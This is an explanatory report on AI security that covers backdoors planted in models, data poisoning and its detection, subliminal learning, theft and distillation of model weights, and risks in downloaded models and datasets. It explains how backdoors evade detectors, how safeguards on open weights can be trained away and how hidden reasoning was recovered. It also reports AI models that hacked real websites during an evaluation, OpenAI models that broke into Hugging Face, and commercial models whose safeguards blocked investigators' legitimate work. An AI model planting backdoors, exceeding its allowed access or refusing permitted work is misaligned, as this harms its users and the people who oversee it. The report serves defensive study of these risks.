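Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the firm may have kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and could sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether the bank could ever detect this.

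Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a yes-or-no classifier h, and the dishonest one produces another, h̃, together with a secret key. With the key, the firm can quickly turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h much better than by guessing. As is usual in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

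The paper contains two main constructions. The first can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. An outsider who can only query the model can't find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. Seeing some of the firm's altered applications doesn't help an outsider make a new one, either.

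The second construction is more disturbing because the tampering stays undetectable even when the bank has the complete model and all the training data. The firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from random ones, so no efficient test can distinguish the finished model from an honestly trained one. The proof relies on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard. It also covers only an older learning method called random Fourier features and simple neural networks with a single hidden layer, a much narrower range of models than the first construction covers.

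Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. Their result is also a problem for the training view of AI security. Even if someone invented a perfect method for training classifiers to resist manipulation, a dishonest trainer could produce one that no efficient test could distinguish from a resistant classifier, but that could be manipulated on every input.

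### Why someone who only poisons data has it harder

This does not prove that poisoned language models are undetectable. The theorem applies to classifiers and assumes an attacker who controls the training run or can edit the finished model. Someone who only gets documents onto the web has no control over the run, including its starting numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that poisoning is probably not undetectable in their strongest sense, because existing defences can pick up the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave.

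Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more specific limit on the attacker. The attacker labels a set of inputs according to a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the model then goes through ordinary training on those labels. If the model learns when to misbehave, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the attacker's backdoor is wrong on no more than 5 per cent of triggers and 5 per cent of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule will be equally good. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

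Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the data grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

Kaneko assumes that the defender already has inputs that set off the backdoor, from red teaming or an earlier attack. The result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret instead of only choosing the labels. The proof is therefore much less useful to a company that doesn't suspect an attack than to one cleaning up after an incident, which can hope to block all the triggers and not only the ones it has seen.

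### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data and removing anything suspicious is the most obvious defence, but it is less reliable than it sounds because of subliminal learning, a phenomenon discovered in 2025.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The lists didn't mention cats, yet the student sometimes picked up the obsession. It sometimes began answers with "Purrfect!" or said cats when asked about its favourite animal.

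The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when the researchers fine-tuned them through OpenAI's service, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Another team found it in one of Google's Gemma models. A person or program checking the numbers for references to cats would have found none.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper argues that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, models trained in other ways are less at risk. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the case where the effect was most reliable. Passing on a fondness for cats is also very different from passing on a backdoor with a trigger. Still, companies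 often train models on text written by other models, sometimes without permission, and they can't rely only on a filter for bad content to check that text.

### How well the 2026 detectors work

If the data looks clean, a defender can examine the model. Several methods published in 2026 do this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, since a backdoor planted during fine-tuning must be in the difference between the two.

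*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has the best results. Its method scores each suspect model on how unusual its weight changes from fine-tuning are, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than that of every clean model set aside for comparison. It caught every backdoor in the paper. But when the researchers trained six clean models with different settings, two set off the alarm because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. After the researchers corrected the scores for the overall size of the changes, none of the six set off the alarm, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in the test.

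A detector that raises no false alarms on only six clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The 50 detections are stronger evidence, though they came from only a few attack designs. The safety margin was also smaller on Qwen than on SmolLM2, the model on which the researchers developed the method. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2 scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the alarm threshold. Those of Qwen scored 1.34 to 4.52 times the threshold, which was based on a single clean model. All of these models are small.

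*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests a different approach, in which a language model reads a one-page summary of how an update changed another model's weights and decides whether the update looks malicious. This takes only one request per update. The language model missed seven backdoored updates and flagged twelve clean ones.

In most of the missed cases, the reviewer had a little evidence of poisoning but didn't act on it. Poison made up 4 per cent of the fine-tuning data in five of the seven missed cases, much more than the tiny shares that worked in pretraining. Most of the false alarms on clean updates came from mistakenly detecting one word replacing another inside a file path or web address. Reviewing again doesn't help much. Under changed instructions, the reviewer again flagged five of seven ordinary clean updates that it had wrongly flagged before,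 so the cause was mainly the summary rather than chance in a single reading.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers a way to search for the trigger. On an open copy of Anthropic's sleeper agents, built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the method ranked phrases close in meaning to the trigger highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. A human investigator can still try variations on these phrases, whereas with trial and error, an investigator can't tell when a guess is close. On a backdoor planted by another research group, the method identified the general style of the trigger.

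Anthropic is trying something more direct with what it calls introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning.

This is progress, but most of the tests assume that the defender has a trustworthy earlier version of the model to compare with. A company checking its own fine-tuning has one, but a developer worried about pretraining doesn't, because any poison would have been there from the start.

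### How Anthropic rates the danger

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a claim titled "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". The report defines misalignment, roughly, as processing by a model that a reasonable, fully informed person would not accept. Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system caused it on purpose, and the definition explicitly includes data poisoning. After rating this risk low, the report covers only accidental problems in the rest of its misalignment analysis.

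The argument is that, given how Anthropic trains its models, it would be hard to insert a capable backdoor that escaped detection, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe this way.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also guesses that the risk is low but doubts both parts. He worries that the first is wrong, but prefers not to say why publicly. His objection to the second is that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended. He is also sceptical that Anthropic would notice trouble. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

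Anthropic's earlier statements make the first part look less secure too. In February, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the company expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". In April, a correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarified that the company had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system. If backdoors are hard to catch, the low rating depends heavily on nobody wanting to plant one.

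METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the report that contains this claim. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They assessed Anthropic's reasoning but did not search for backdoors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

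Anthropic's report is also limited to catastrophes, such as a model corrupting safety research or helping to take over an organisation's systems. It would not cover a backdoor that approves a few fraudulent payments, which far more people have a motive to plant.

### Checking the data, the model or the record

A big advantage of inspecting the data is that false alarms do little harm. A developer loses very little if a filter wrongly discards 1 per cent of a web-sized collection, and nobody has to work out whether each rejected page was malicious. Souly and colleagues add that the defender moves second, since the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer examines them. Filters should do well against gibberish. They will do worse against a polite email approving an invoice, which looks like thousands of genuine ones, and they may fail entirely against subliminal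 traits. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model to respond to a secret prompt that never appears in the training data.

Inspecting a trained model can reveal poisoning that wasn't apparent in the data, but each false alarm requires someone to investigate the model or repeat its training. If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, it will flag about 50 clean models for every backdoored one. After the first few dozen false alarms, staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

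False-alarm rates also depend on what researchers count as a clean case. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) studies a related attack that poisons the notes an agent saves and rereads later. The researchers first measured false alarms only in sessions that contained poison but where the attack failed. When they then tested ordinary use, across 13 models and 4,160 sessions, the detector flagged 41 per cent of harmless sessions. They had announced the plan for this test in advance and published the bad result, which most developers of detectors have not done.

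A provenance record, which shows where data came from and what happened to it, doesn't reveal whether the data was poisoned. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article, the record will correctly show that the text came from Wikipedia. Provenance is mainly useful after someone discovers poisoned data, when the developer needs to know which models learned from the bad source and what to remove before retraining. It also discourages insiders from tampering, because they would leave a trail.

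A stronger kind of record could protect the bank from a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods by which a firm could prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, with random numbers it didn't choose. The firm would then have had no opportunity to plant a backdoor, so the bank wouldn't have to detect one. Such a proof takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself, and it helps only when the customer knows exactly what training it wants. It also doesn't protect against poison in the agreed data. Confirming that a downloaded file is the model its maker trained is a separate problem, which depends on signatures and on who controls the download.

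A developer therefore has most reason to spend money on screening the data, keep records in case the filters fail, and use model inspection for fine-tuned models, where a clean original exists for comparison. The email assistant's owner could more simply stop training on messages from strangers, or require a person to approve every payment.

### What would show that detection is good enough

The fairest test of backdoor detection would be blind. One team would fine-tune several hundred models and poison some of them by changing only the training data. A second team would receive the models without knowing how many had backdoors, what the backdoors did or which settings the first team had used. The first team would know how the detectors worked and try to evade them, because real attackers can read the same papers. To show with reasonable confidence that false alarms occur in fewer than 1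 per cent of clean models, the second team would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Researchers can afford to fine-tune a few hundred small models but not to pretrain several hundred large ones, so evidence about the leading models will have to come from a few expensive runs. The most useful runs would repeat the 250-document experiment on a model of current size, with the same harmless gibberish, and then put the model through all the training that turns a raw model into a product. If the backdoor disappeared every time, poisoning the web would look like a poor way to attack the leading models, and attention could move to fine-tuning data. If it survived, developers would need filters that can find a few hundred bad documents among billions.

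## Can a model be stolen or copied without a software flaw?

An employee who needs a model's weights for work, or a thief with that employee's password, can copy them even if all the software involved works as intended. A competitor can imitate a model without seeing its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them. In 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, in one case through more than 151 million exchanges. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

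Someone who steals a model's weights has the complete model and can run it without classifiers, monitoring or the risk of having an account suspended. An imitation is a different model that has learned some of the original's abilities. Published weights also provide the complete model, but they are available to everyone.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

Theft is attractive because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens with a finished model. As well as the weights, a thief needs the architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is much harder to protect, since an engineer can memorise it and a thief may be able to infer it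 from the weights.

RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies and most of the others security specialists. It listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems, though not necessarily to steal models. The last column of the table below applies the bug-free-code test, which RAND doesn't use.

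| RAND's category | Routes | Would they work if all the code did what its authors intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | No |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Mostly |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Some would |
| Bypassing the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy | 3 | Some would |
| Attacks specific to AI, including distillation | 5 | Some would |
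| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps and hardware leakage | 3 | Mostly |
| Physical access | 7 | Mostly |
| Supply chain | 3 | Some would |
| Bribery, extortion and other use of people | 5 | Yes |

Only about nine of the 38 routes clearly need a flaw in code or configuration. This count doesn't show what share of thefts involve bugs, because the list gives no frequencies and most real thefts combine several routes. RAND points out that running unauthorised code is a key tool for stealing credentials and attacking suppliers. Fixing bugs would therefore remove a step from many attacks whose final step doesn't look like hacking.

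A fix only helps if it is installed on the machine that has the flaw. The break-in at LastPass, which makes a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years, but the employee had not installed it, so finding the flaw again would not have helped.

### Routes that survive bug-fixing

RAND's experts worried about insiders more consistently than about almost anything else. A login check can't stop an engineer like the one who sold the email assistant's weights, but a developer can limit what her access allows. For example, it can give her a program that runs experiments on the weights and returns the results but has no command for copying them. The developer can also give fewer people access. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the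 low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical for a company whose business is working on the model.

Someone with stolen credentials can use a model as if they were authorized. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible to them for about two weeks. They could use the models but did not get the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of the same name, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors got the key through a bug, but buying it from a careless colleague would have given them the same access.

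An attacker with physical access can steal a model even if the code is correct, for example by taking the disk that stores it. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and also lists more extreme attacks such as armed break-ins and military takeover.

Hardware can also leak information. A chip's timing, power use and emitted signals vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and someone who measures them closely enough can sometimes work out part of what the chip was doing. An encryption key is probably the most useful thing to steal this way, since it is tiny compared with the weights. Developers can add random noise or make every reply take the same time, but both slow the system down. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how practical such attacks are.

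In discussing systems that face a persistent attacker, RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd: "the attack surface is the vulnerability." The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try. On this view, developers gain more from shrinking it than from continuing to hunt for bugs in it, because some of its weaknesses aren't bugs.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. The higher levels require several independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still has to defeat the rest.

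| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

When RAND published the levels, it said SL5 was "currently not possible". Reaching it would require equipment that nobody had yet developed, and probably help from national security agencies.

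The levels are based on expert opinion rather than measurements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the highest levels ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system would ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Secrecy makes this disagreement hard to settle. Several experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

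The levels are also dated, because RAND based them on what attackers could do in 2024, before AI models could find unknown flaws by the thousand. If criminals can now get the kind of flaws that once took a state agency months to find, measures that were enough for SL3 may no longer be.

### What the developers say they do

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on the company's model weights. Under these controls, two people must approve access, computers run only approved programs, and staff log in with hardware keys from authorised devices. People with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Other controls divide up the network, restrict where the company stores data and where commands may come from, look for unusual activity, and limit how much data can leave.

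The list is sensible, and most of the controls on it work against a stolen password as well as a software flaw. But Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell which ones to discount.

Anthropic is more open about which attackers the controls are meant to stop. It aims to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown flaws, and it says that no leading developer currently can. That puts it roughly at RAND's SL3, except that SL3 also covers some of the insiders Anthropic excludes. This gap could be large, because Anthropic runs its models on several other companies' computers, and some of those companies' staff may have as much practical access as Anthropic's own.

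The company also expects theft to get harder to prevent. Each new data centre gives attackers another target, and some providers have weaker security than others. Better models help attackers faster than defences mature. Progress against jailbreaks and distillation, which are easier ways to misuse or imitate a model, also makes its weights more valuable to steal and could push determined attackers towards theft.

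OpenAI names fewer measures. For GPT-6 Astra, it lists "checkpoint encryption" and stricter isolation among its steps to secure internal development, but doesn't explain how they work or which attackers they should stop. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training program saves, usually many times during a run. Only someone with the key can read an encrypted checkpoint, so encryption should defeat a thief who takes a disk or copies the file from storage.

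Encrypting the weights does much less to stop an attacker who controls the machine that runs the model. The program has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and the attacker may be able to read them at that point. An insider who can use the key doesn't need to break the encryption.

RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, a partial solution in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it, but in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use with large models. RAND requires some encryption even at SL1, better handling of keys at SL2, and confidential computing at SL4. "Checkpoint encryption" could therefore mean anything from a basic precaution to part of a very strong system.

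### Why a slow connection helps

A password can leave a building on a scrap of paper, but the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes. A thief who wants to send them over a network needs time, T, which depends on the size of the file, S, and the rate at which data can leave, r:

T = S / r

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, copying them over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second takes about half an hour. If the developer limits the connection to a megabyte a second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives someone a fair chance of noticing.

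The limit needn't affect customers much. A thousand-word answer is about 6,000 bytes, so the restricted machine could still send more than 160 such answers every second. The defence works because a model's answers are tiny compared with the model. It works whether the thief got in through a bug, a bribe or a stolen key.

Thieves can shorten the 23 days. Storing each weight less precisely might shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. Sending different parts from ten machines at once would divide the time by ten again, to about 14 hours. The limit therefore has to cover the developer's whole network, but a busy company also has a legitimate need to move weights quickly between its own data centres.

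This may be why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to ordinary work. The arithmetic supports the first group when a machine only answers customers, and the second when researchers use it every day. RAND wants the limit built into hardware from SL4 upwards, since an attacker who controls a machine can switch off a software limit. Neither kind of limit stops someone from physically carrying away a disk that holds the model.

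### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation copies a model's behavior without access to its weights. The imitator sends the model, called the teacher, many requests and saves the answers. The imitator then trains a second model, the student, to assign each saved answer a higher probability given the same request. This is much like the training on example answers that turns a raw model into an assistant, except that another company's model wrote the examples.

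Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to distillation done secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission. The company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the imitators it describes went through resellers with thousands of accounts opened under false identities and with stolen payment cards.

Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are the most valuable for copying it, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from final results. Developers hide or summarise the reasoning, so imitators try to recover it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one unnamed lab that tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign from the few that worked.

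Part of this resembles exploiting a software flaw. Anthropic's system returns a reference to Claude's hidden reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found a way to turn the reference back into the full text. Anthropic is changing how the system handles those references. But no patch can stop customers from keeping the visible answers, because they are paying for those answers.

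### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report on misuse added four companies and gave much larger numbers. All the figures below are Anthropic's.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
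| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

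SenseTime, the seventh company, allegedly bought saved conversations from data vendors. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to run its own reselling service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

An earlier figure for Alibaba shows why these campaigns are hard to spot. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter Reuters saw in June, counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Those dates overlap with the period in the table, so the two figures can't be added. The average was about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an active customer might also send. The campaign was more conspicuous at its peak, when some 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each.

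Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of requests built the same way. Banning accounts one at a time doesn't achieve much. Even when Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude in secret and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. These requests are especially hard to recognise as distillation because real people wrote them for real purposes. They also disclosed those people's secrets to a foreign company, including working passwords and, in one case, surveillance records of one person from cameras in Chengdu.

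### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic says it has linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity. In February it said some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published enough of it for anyone else to check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and uses the campaigns to argue for the American export controls that restrict their chip supply.

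The accused have said little in public. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said distillation is common in the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees, but this doesn't address the allegations about fake accounts and stolen cards.

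Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers to train three generations of its Qwen models. Anthropic also reports large gains in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But nobody outside Alibaba can say how much the answers improved Qwen. An imitation model learns best what its training examples cover, so its abilities will probably be more uneven than the original's.

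An imitation may also be less safe than the original. Anthropic argues that it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company making it can leave refusals out of the training data, and the original's separate classifiers never appear in the answers. In Anthropic's experiments, a student model could also gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mentioned either, because it had become better at reasoning in general. Student models can also pick up subtler traits from unrelated data, but that is a poor way to pass on a safeguard.

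### Whether distillation can be stopped

Besides hiding Claude's reasoning, Anthropic rewrites some of the text that Claude produces between steps of a long task. A small model, Haiku 4.5, paraphrases these passages in shorter form so that honest customers can still follow them but a student model trained on them should learn less. Anthropic tested its defences by training student models on real transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that the students' gains fell clearly in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. As of July, the rewriting covered only Fable 5, although the copying campaigns had mostly targeted Opus models. Anthropic called its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

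Blocking nearly every request may not be enough to stop a distillation attack. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of risky abilities. If the company had blocked 99.9 per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 151,000 would still have got through. One transcript can contain many exchanges, so these might have fallen short of the threshold, but they would have come close. A defence that makes each answer less useful for training another model looks more promising than one that has to catch nearly every request.

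According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so it turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, believing both had weaker protection. The safeguards protected Fable but didn't stop Zhipu from trying to copy other models. As long as several companies sell similar models, an imitator can choose the least protected one.

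### Open weights cannot be recalled

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. This lets a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and most of the research on detecting backdoors depends on models whose internals outsiders can examine. RAND excludes these models from its framework because there is no point in guarding weights against theft when anyone can download them.

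Training put the model's refusals into its weights, so anyone with the weights can remove those refusals by training the model further on examples of compliance. This takes little training compared with the original, because the model already has the knowledge and only its refusals have to change. Souly and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Someone who wanted to remove the safeguards altogether would leave out the trigger.

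A developer can publish a safer version later but can't make anyone use it. People who run OpenBSD want its patches because the flaw endangers them, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old version. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June because every customer was using Anthropic's copy, but no one can switch off a model saved on thousands of private computers.

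A leak has the same result without anyone deciding on it. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had already leaked and could no longer be recovered, and it cites news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A company can also distil a protected model and publish the student, which makes some of the original's abilities available to everyone, however well its developer secured it. Zhipu allegedly ran a campaign to copy hacking skills shortly before it released GLM 5.3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes GLM 5.3 as being as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic still restricts to invited organisations, but this is one person's opinion, with no test to support it. Still, developers gain less from guarding their models as freely available ones approach the same capability.

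### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can't judge how secure a model's weights are from a list of controls. A rule requiring approval by two people, for example, is much weaker if 2,000 employees can give that approval than if 20 can. Developers could publish three figures that would be of little help to a thief: how many employees can give approval, how many copies of the weights exist, and how long it would take to send one out at the highest permitted rate.

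A developer could also hire a team to try to steal the weights, then report how far the team got and how long it took anyone to notice. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code and permission to act as an insider. The results would be better evidence of security than the absence of known thefts, since skilled state hackers often stay undetected for years.

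Some details have to stay secret from the public, but an independent reviewer can see them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered a different part of an Anthropic report, and its reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A similar review of weight security could show whether the six hidden caveats are serious. It could also examine errors in security processes like those Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that those errors posed no significant risk with that model but that the same standard would be too low for more capable ones.

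Outsiders would also need to hear about security failures. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) classes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. If the law required developers to report such incidents promptly, the absence of a report would be better evidence that no theft had occurred, though developers can't report thefts they haven't detected.

A neutral body should check the distillation claims by inspecting the account records and hearing the accused companies' side. The defences are easier to test. An independent team could train the same student model once on protected answers and once on unprotected ones, try as hard as a real imitator would to get around the protection, and publish the difference in results.

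The most informative test for an open-weight model is to have a skilled team train out its safeguards before release, then measure what the resulting model can do. Somebody will make that version within days of publication, so releasing the model effectively releases that version too.

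## Can downloaded models, datasets and agent extensions be trusted?

A company that downloads a model can confirm that the file is exactly the one its publisher signed, and can usually find out whether opening it would run hidden code. But the company may know little about how the model will behave, because publishers can also sign harmful models. Third parties, often volunteers, also modify models before they reach users. None of the 198 popular compressed models that researchers examined in August 2026 came with a full enough record for an outsider to repeat the compression and check the result.

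### What travels with a model

Suppose the company with the email assistant wants to run an open-weight model on its own computers. The original is too large, so the company downloads a copy that a volunteer has compressed. It adds an adapter, a small file of extra weights, which somebody else trained to recognise spam. The compressed file includes a prompt template, and the adapter comes with code for loading it. The company then downloads a public dataset for fine-tuning and installs the calendar extension. The assistant now depends on files from half a dozen strangers.

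Downloaded models, datasets and agent extensions can do harm through a software flaw, an intended feature that an attacker can abuse, or content that changes what the model does.

| Artifact | What it does | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Stores the weights | Content; in some formats, also an intended feature that runs code |
| Loading code | Sets up a model with an unusual design | Intended feature |
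| Adapter | Adjusts a model for one job | Content |
| Prompt template | Arranges a conversation into the text the model reads | Content; occasionally a flaw in the program that processes it |
| Compressed copy | Lets a model run on cheaper computers | Content |
| Dataset loader | Reads and prepares a dataset | Intended feature, or a flaw in the software around it |
| Agent extension | Gives an agent instructions and tools | Content, and scripts that run as an intended feature |

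### Model files that run code

Many models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, use a format called pickle, the Python programming language's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the author saved. Some fetch a function from the user's computer, and others run it. A normal file uses these instructions to rebuild the model. Pickle's design also lets a malicious file run system commands as soon as someone opens it, so there is no bug to fix.

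Safer formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, store the weights as data in a fixed layout. They have no instruction for running a function, so loading a file can't run an attacker's code unless the program that reads it has a bug. This is about as close as AI security has come to the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection.

People have been slow to switch away from pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked the popularity of different formats for about two years and predicted that pickle would remain a risk for a few more years.

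A safe format also doesn't protect users from the other files in the repository. New model designs often need their own Python code, because a settings file can't describe them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. Users must turn on a setting before the code will run, but many developers in online discussions wrongly thought the setting only let the software read information about the model.

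It is hard to say how much of this code is dangerous. One checking tool flagged 7.7 per cent of the repositories, but 78 per cent of its warnings were about a single low-risk coding habit. A search for signs of malware flagged 7 per cent, and most of the matches were for a 3D graphics format. Of the five platforms that Siddiq and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face had documented malware scanning as of October 2025, and none fully isolated the loading code from the rest of the computer.

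### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset could run code on a machine that processes uploads, either through a loader that accepted outside code or through a flaw that let text in the dataset's configuration run as code. The intruder got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. OpenAI (2026) later identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, which it was testing internally for hacking ability.

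The attack arrived in a dataset, but it mostly belongs with software vulnerabilities. The configuration flaw is clearly one, since correct code would have treated the text as plain text. The loader is less clear because its purpose was to run outside code, but presumably nobody at Hugging Face meant that code to reach the company's credentials. Hugging Face closed both routes. A model that searches source code for flaws might well have found them first, but it would not have helped against a dataset of poisoned examples.

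Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and it checked that its own published software was clean. Users mostly have to trust the company's finding about the models, but they could have checked the models themselves if the publishers had signed them.

The investigation also depended on a downloaded model. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials outside the company.

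### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

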